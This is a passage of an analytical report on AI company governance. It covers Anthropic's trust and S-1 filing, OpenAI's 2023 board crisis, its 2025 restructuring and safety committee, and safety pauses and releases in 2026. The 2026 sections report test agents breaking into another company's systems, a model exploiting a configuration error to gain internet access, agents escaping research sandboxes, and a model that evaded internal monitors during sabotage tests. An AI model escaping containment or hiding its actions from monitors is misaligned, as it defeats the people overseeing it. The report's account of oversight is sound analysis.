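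In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees would presumably do this through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement among several groups.

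Fried and Reiter wanted investors to have the power to end the trust's control. If Mowshowitz is right, public investors no longer have that power because they cannot win a general vote against the founders.

This should make trustees worry less about investors and more about the founders and staff. Employees may be better judges of a safety dispute than investors, since some of them test the models and many joined because of the company's mission. But they also own stock, work for the founders, and may believe in a model they have spent a year building. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

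Delaware law normally requires a company's board to propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. The trust's four directors could refuse to propose one that weakened the trust. The founders and employees could therefore overrule the trust only if the charter let them bypass the board.

### If the trustees wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model can help amateurs break into banks' computer systems. The founders think the planned safeguards are good enough and want to release the model in three weeks, but the trustees think the safeguards will fail.

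Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. Under Delaware law the board could make the decision itself, but if it does nothing, the chief executive and his staff can release the model.

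The trustees would first have to learn about the problem. Lawyers said in 2023 that the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain board actions. That right might not cover a release that managers approve without a board vote. Narasimhan or Liddell could warn the trustees if managers had shown the test results to the safety and risk committee.

The trustees would then have to agree with one another. With four in office, they could split evenly, and two trustees probably could not act alone.

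Even if the trustees all agreed, the trust couldn't order Anthropic to hold the model back. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has authority over who sits on the board but can't dismiss the chief executive directly. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected. Those directors owe their duties to the company, including the duty to balance profit against the public benefit, and could honestly conclude that the safeguards were adequate.

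If all four directors agreed with the trustees, they could stop the release by four votes to three. Under Delaware's default rules, four of the seven are also enough to hold a meeting, so the others couldn't block the decision by staying away. But if one of the four sided with the founders, the vote would be four to three in favour of release.

The trust could then replace that director. Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware law allows a stockholder with enough votes to act in writing without a meeting, and the trust is the only holder of Class T stock. The trustees might need only a few days if they had a replacement ready, but three weeks could easily be too short if they had to find someone, brief them on the model and obtain the additional approval for the seat.

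Suppose the trust succeeds and the board votes to delay the model, but Dario Amodei refuses to comply. The same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive. He would keep his board seat, because the founders' votes elect him to it.

Anthropic's founders couldn't use their 50.1% to remove the four directors and reverse the decision. Musk could do that at SpaceX, and Zuckerberg could at Meta. On paper, a decision against the founders is therefore more likely to hold at Anthropic than at either SpaceX or Meta.

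The founders could still ask employees to join them in overruling the trust, if the charter allows it, or threaten to resign and take senior researchers with them. Organising a vote at a listed company would probably take weeks, during which the model would stay unreleased and testers could gather more evidence. A threat to resign could work overnight. Four directors might reverse their own decision if they expected to lose most of the company's best researchers, and no voting rule can prevent that.

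If Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to hold back a model and the trust's four directors thought he was exaggerating the danger, the same votes would also let them order its release and replace him if he refused. The arrangement makes Anthropic safer only if the trustees and their directors judge danger at least as well as the founders do.

### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns that it may make decisions that hurt profits, and that the interests of the founders or the trust may differ from those of investors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the structure would also make an unwanted takeover harder. Anthropic has long worried about authoritarian governments gaining control of AI, so it may fear a hostile buyer for reasons most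 companies don't have.

To show that it accepts commercial costs, Anthropic cites its decision not to build image and video generators, which left more computing power for research and safety. It also gave only selected customers access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. These examples show that the founders sometimes put other goals ahead of immediate sales, but Anthropic made both decisions before the Class F share existed, so they don't show that the founders needed 50.1% of the votes. The company might reply that it was private then, and that shareholders in a listed company would have objected more.

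Even without the Class F share, investors could not have forced a release by winning the general vote, because that vote elects only three of the seven directors and the trust elects the majority. The share mainly protects the founders' own board seats and gives them control over matters such as shareholder proposals. It also stops investors from using a general vote to weaken the trust without the founders' help, which may be its most useful contribution to safety.

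Mowshowitz makes a different objection, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four current trustees fit that description, since none is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Stubbs, who advises the US government on scientific questions in national security, is probably the best prepared of them to question a technical report.

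Much of the trustees' job is to choose good directors and judge whether managers are being honest with them, which doesn't require a researcher's knowledge of AI. They can ask experts for advice, but if experts disagreed about whether a safeguard would work, the trustees would have to decide which ones to believe. They could fill the empty fifth seat with someone who has tested AI models for dangerous abilities.

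Frazier calls the choice of five people for such a powerful role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which he thinks could preserve the mission, since the founders knew what they wanted the trust to protect, or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. That doubt should fade as trustees choose their own successors, but a group that picks its own members can keep appointing people who avoid conflict.

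Some investors objected to the listing itself. SOC Investment Group, an American organisation that works with union pension funds, urged the bank Morgan Stanley to postpone it and on November 10 told prospective investors to be cautious. Anthropic's public offering still raised about $81 billion before the banks sold extra shares, and on November 20 the stock closed at $88.91, 7% above the offer price.

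Buyers may have expected the founders' control to improve returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors who bought for this reason were relying on the founders' commercial judgement and had little reason to ask whether four trustees could stop the founders from releasing a dangerous model.

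## OpenAI's board from the 2023 dismissal to today

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, but agreed to take him back four days later because staff threatened to resign. A similar threat could undo a decision by Anthropic's directors. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised itself under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit parent now has a committee that can stop the release of a model without dismissing anyone.

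### The board's power and its stated reason

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole organisation. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. Even Microsoft had no seat on the board, despite an investment that Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) puts at $13 billion.

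The board had six members in November 2023. Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman was the company's president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work at OpenAI. Sutskever and these three outsiders formed a majority and dismissed Altman at a meeting that Brockman did not attend.

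The board said in a public statement, which Fan and Nguyen quote, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its job. It gave no examples. An anonymous source told the press that the real conflict was between Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercial products, and Sutskever and his allies, who favoured the nonprofit mission.

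### Five days in November

The board also removed Brockman as chair. It wanted him to stay on as president, but he quit the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to Brockman, she was the only senior manager who knew about the dismissal in advance. By the next day, a Saturday, the press was reporting that the directors wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

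On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI lab. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

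Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. He and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. D'Angelo stayed as a director, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter whom the employees' letter had requested, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors.

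### The outside review and the directors' testimony

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, they found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down. They found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. They also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

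OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI published only this summary, not the full report. The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, but one of them, Taylor, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed.

The former directors testified under oath in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Former directors said the board removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The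 Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and said that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

Murati, who worked closely with Altman, said in recorded testimony that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). When Altman was asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." He acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive.

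The review and the testimony are compatible. The former directors said they could no longer rely on Altman to inform them about the company's work, and did not attribute his dismissal to a dangerous model. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that doubts about its oversight were growing just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board that isn't kept informed may be unable to tell whether a release is safe, so a loss of trust can be a safety problem even when nobody is worried about a particular product.

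One allegation at the trial, if true, would connect the two more directly. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Molo's claim was true, and the court never decided whether it was.

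On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims, Michigan Public (2026) reports. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), or on whether Microsoft had helped, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what the former directors said about Altman. Musk said he would appeal.

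### Why the dismissal did not hold

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. They had learned enough to distrust him, though by their own account they could not be sure what else he was keeping from them. But they could not make the dismissal last. They reversed it themselves and gave up most of their seats because the company otherwise appeared likely to lose almost all its staff.

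One explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, completing an inquiry or letting Altman respond. They gave employees only one vague sentence as a reason and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. A board with a detailed case and a willing successor might have kept the support of more employees.

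But a slower process would also have given Altman time to organise. McCauley testified that after the dismissal she and other directors heard that he and Brockman were phoning employees and calling it an "evil coup". Showing employees the evidence might not have been enough either. Murati, who later testified that Altman had been deceptive, signed the letter demanding his return. If she already believed this in 2023, she must have thought losing him would be worse.

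Employees also had money at stake. The press reported at the time that they were about to sell some of their equity at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. In their letter, they gave other reasons, accusing the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". These motives are hard to separate because about 96% of the staff signed, so people with little equity must have signed at nearly the same rate as people with a lot. Some may have signed mainly because their colleagues had.

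Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave much more credible. Without it, 700 people would have had to find new jobs separately, and many would probably have stayed. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for the computing power to train and run its models, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. Weiss expects a start-up's main backer to put this kind of pressure on a mission guardian. The directors could have bet that Microsoft would eventually accept a replacement for Altman, because it had a lot to lose if OpenAI collapsed. But if they were wrong, they would have destroyed the organisation they were supposed to protect.

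Fried, the Harvard law professor who wants to let investors remove guardians, blames the design itself. He told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman stayed, the directors most concerned with safety left, and leading safety researchers later left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI later closed two of its safety teams, including hers, and she resigned.

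The dismissal may not have caused all of this, since commercial pressure was already growing and some researchers might have left anyway. Fried's remedy would not have made the dismissal last. If investors could have removed the directors, they would probably have done so over the weekend and reinstated Altman. The threat of removal might even have kept the directors from dismissing him, which would have spared OpenAI the crisis but left the directors with a chief executive they didn't trust.

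One case can't show which of these explanations matters most, and they could all be partly right. Better preparation would not have given the directors a second supplier of computing power, and having one would not have made the staff trust them. Each explanation also applies less strongly to smaller decisions. Employees who threaten to leave over the loss of a popular chief executive may well accept a one-month delay to a model, which affects them much less.

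### The October 2025 agreement

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit, which would instead pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed for changes, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

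The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them, regardless of the size of its stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the Foundation's written approval before the company can change its stated mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares.

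The table is based mainly on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group's members are critics of the restructuring and include a former OpenAI employee. The nonprofit's earlier financial shares are estimates from press reports.

| | Until October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole organisation | Only the powers of a minority shareholder | Appoints the company's directors and can block decisions on safety |
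| Weight of profit in safety decisions | Mission came first | Directors would at most balance the mission against profit | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Weight of profit in other decisions | Mission came first | Same balance | Mission no longer comes first |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
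| Attorneys general | Could oversee the business through the nonprofit | Almost no oversight of the business | Oversee the nonprofit's use of its powers and can enforce the agreement |

Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors, but they need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about 90% of their own votes (66.7 ÷ 74), assuming one vote per share. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors therefore can't easily take over the board, but they could remove one or two cautious directors if nearly unanimous.

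The larger stake gives the Foundation a financial reason to avoid delays. If a delay cut the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on grants. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year over the full period. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions towards speed. The directors would not receive the money personally, but they could persuade themselves that a richer Foundation does more for humanity.

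It is also unclear whether the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up. At the Musk trial, Schizer said the nonprofit had not adequately valued what it received in the 2025 restructuring or in an earlier deal with Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Delaware's attorney general had hired an independent financial adviser before deciding not to object to the restructuring.

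### A committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks and can halt its release, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The company's charter forbids directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security, so the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation does not apply to those decisions.

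The agreement also lets public officials, not only shareholders, hold OpenAI to its promises. California can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement, and either attorney general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

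Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, so the agreement entitles him to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and to receive any safety information the directors receive. This only partly addresses McCauley's complaint about 2023, because managers still decide what to tell the directors.

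When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, its other members were D'Angelo, former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and retired general Paul Nakasone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined in September 2026. If the earlier members have all stayed, three of the five also sit on the company's board.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions before final reviews had delayed other models. He said it had met no resistance. The names of the models and the lengths of the delays aren't public, so it is hard to tell whether the committee stopped anything managers badly wanted to release.

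It is also unclear how a release reaches the committee. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of staff assesses each model's risks, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. Under the agreement, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract that grants this right or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell whether every important release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

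The committee also cannot be more independent than the Foundation's board, which appoints it. The board could not abolish the committee's power to halt releases without breaking the agreement, but it could replace members who used that power too often. The agreement bars only the committee's chair from serving on the company's board.

### Nine directors on both boards

In July 2026, OpenAI added two bankers to both boards: David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interprets their appointment as preparation for selling shares to the public, which could happen in 2027. According to Not For Private Gain, both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

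Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. The agreement required a second such director within a year, and he was appointed on September 9, several weeks before the deadline. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

He expresses much more worry about AI than most company directors would. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside. If managers present weak evidence that a model is safe, he should be better able than a banker to see the gaps in it.

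The Foundation now has eleven directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, can't remove the company's directors by themselves. If each director has one vote and all eleven take part, they need the support of at least four people who serve on both boards. Those four would have to vote, as directors of the charity, to overrule a company they also help run. To address this conflict, the agreement provides for annual training on their two sets of duties.

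### Whether oversight is stronger than in 2023

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. She is less confident about how directors who serve on both boards will behave, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She adds that companies have to disclose so little that their governance is hard to judge.

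OpenAI's nonprofit has less control over the business than it had in 2023, when it could put the mission first in any decision, including ones about lobbying or which products to build. In return, it has gained a specific power over releases and a chair with a right to information, and two public officials can now check whether it is doing its job. In a dispute about one dangerous model, these changes may be more useful than the general authority it lost.

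*OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics, concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It objects mainly to the overlap between the boards, but also points to deals with companies in which directors have a personal interest. About two months after the agreement, for example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a software company that partners with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad decision, but a director with money in a supplier may hesitate to slow OpenAI's growth.

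The same critics object that OpenAI dropped an explicit reference to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thinks this matters little, because the agreements still require the Foundation to focus on safety and let it veto releases. A binding duty seems more important than one word in a mission statement, if the attorneys general are willing to enforce it.

Fried argues instead that under the new structure the Foundation's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", so they could still do something rash. He doesn't expect this from the current board, most of whose members also help to run the company, but thinks that their successors may be less accommodating. Replacing more of the shared directors with people like Christiano would reduce Aprill's and the report card's concern that directors are too close to the business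 to stop it, but would increase Fried's concern that future directors will be free to damage it.

Toner and McCauley testified that Altman misled the directors in 2023. Even under the new rules, the committee depends on information from the company, which Altman still runs, so it could be misled too. Staff of its own would help it check what managers say. The agreement lets the Foundation request employees and other resources from the company free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what it needs. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor had testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

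OpenAI might also try to weaken the agreement. Fried would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general for changes when it tries to go public. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent, but voters elect the attorney general, and a successor might care more about keeping a large employer in the state.

None of these provisions would prevent employees from threatening to leave if the Foundation dismissed Altman again, and rival labs would be eager to hire them. An order to hold back one model would be easier to sustain than a dismissal, and the attorneys general could defend it in court.

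## Who took the safety decisions of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice, released a model it rated a critical cybersecurity risk, and held back that model's successor. Executives and safety staff announced these decisions. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but OpenAI has said little about what the committee did in these cases. Anthropic and Meta also held back some of their work, although different people control each company.

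### The first pause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each affected job to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said the company had promised to step in when its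 models' capabilities began to outpace its ability to keep them safe. OpenAI did not mention its board or the committee in either announcement.

OpenAI reported that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Both claims are the company's own, but a lab that only wanted good publicity could have chosen measures that took less time, money and computing power.

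OpenAI's new procedures also let staff stop work faster than any board could. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Directors can't take part in a decision made that quickly, but they can decide who has the power to stop a training run and whether the company will back an employee who stops an expensive one by mistake.

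### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had critical hacking abilities. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1 it confirmed that Astra's hacking abilities were critical, a rating it had never given a model before. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model two days later but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a smaller group.

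The evidence was mixed. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol, but that still left 8.5% for other safeguards to catch.

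However, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer security rules overall. A careful director could have voted either way on this evidence.

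OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves release decisions to the company's leadership, with oversight by the board's committee. But 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news portal, claims that the committee had the final say over releases, including Astra's. This may loosely describe the committee's power to delay a release until its concerns are resolved, a power OpenAI (2025) had already confirmed.

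The Astra release is the best available test of the committee because a more cautious board might have disagreed with managers. During the pauses, managers had already chosen caution, so the committee had less to correct. The committee may have agreed that Astra was safe enough, it may have obtained changes before agreeing, or managers may have gone ahead without asking for its approval. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen safeguards, but it does not say whether the committee asked for any of those delays.

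Christiano, whose expertise might have mattered most, joined the committee on September 9, six days after the release. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the risk of losing control of AI.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1.

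OpenAI told the public about the restart on October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Restarting is riskier than pausing, since an unnecessary pause wastes only time and money. Outsiders learned of the restart 22 days after it happened, too late to question the decision beforehand. The day before the announcement, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

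While training was still paused, OpenAI announced on September 28 that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. This is the year's clearest case of a company holding back a model after its safety staff warned about it.

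Other people may have influenced the decision. Altman and other AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, at a time when companies were under pressure to answer for their models. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival labs, at a staff meeting earlier in September. A delay may also have cost OpenAI less than usual, because it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

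| OpenAI's decision | Date in 2026 | Who announced it | Who decided, on the public record | Recorded part of the board committee | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause some training after the July incident | Announced August 18; largest run restarted August 28 | OpenAI and Altman | The company | None in OpenAI's announcements | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Release GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | OpenAI | The company; its rules assign the decision to leadership | None in its safety statements of September 1 and 3 | The released model's behaviour, but not the internal monitoring |
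| Pause and restart training after the September incident | September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | The company | Only a general reference to oversight, in November | Little; OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23 |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | The company, after its researchers raised concerns | Only a general reference to oversight, in November | Little, because the model was not public |

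### What the committee may have done in private

The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter, who chairs the committee, declined in late 2025 to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. A few months later, he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays. The public might never have learned this without the lawsuit, which was brought for other reasons.

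So OpenAI's failure to mention the committee is weak evidence that it did nothing. Suppose the committee took part in every decision, but OpenAI mentioned it in only one announcement in five. The chance of three announcements in a row without a mention would be

0.8³ ≈ 51%.

OpenAI's statements of August 18, September 1 and September 3 are about what you would expect from a company that doesn't discuss its board.

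The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, which would cover training as well as releases. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says the company's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with an advisory group of senior staff and "overseen by" the committee. This wording could describe a committee that examines every major decision in advance or one that gets a quarterly summary.

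OpenAI's other rules are similarly loose. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, managers present important changes to the committee "for oversight", but the rules do not expressly require the committee's approval. The company may also ask outside experts to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, but does not have to.

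Even an active committee depends on the information it receives, and two disputes in 2026 concerned the staff best placed to provide it. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The other dispute began when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They wrote an open letter to the committee and two other groups they considered responsible for safety oversight. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the July incident. All three deny being the source of a press leak. This is one side of an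 employment dispute, but the committee has good reason to look into it, because employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to bring it bad news.

Staff may also have pushed OpenAI towards caution. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In 2023 employees undid the board's dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave, but a committee that wanted to slow development in 2026 would have had the support of several hundred employees.

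### Anthropic and Meta

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, since a careful lab that stops alone may only let a less careful one get ahead. But the old pledge would have mattered most in a close race, when labs are under the most pressure to continue.

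The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors in the same month. A board with a majority elected by the trust could restore the pledge, but it could also drop it again later. OpenAI's agreement with California is harder to abandon because the company needs the state's consent to end it.

Anthropic nevertheless paused some work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. So the loss of a written promise didn't stop the company from being cautious a few months later, at least in part of its work and for a short time.

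Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He also suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He has enough votes to replace directors who object to a delay, so his control can protect a cautious decision as well as a reckless one.

Three companies with very different structures thus held back work within a few months of one another. A likely reason is that they had similar scares. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during tests. If a trust-elected board, a nonprofit committee and a controlling founder all slow down after an alarming incident, their responses are little evidence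 of which structure is best. Differences in structure would matter more when the evidence is disputed and nothing has yet gone visibly wrong. The incidents also differed between the companies, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of ownership from other factors.

### Altman's reason for delaying a share listing

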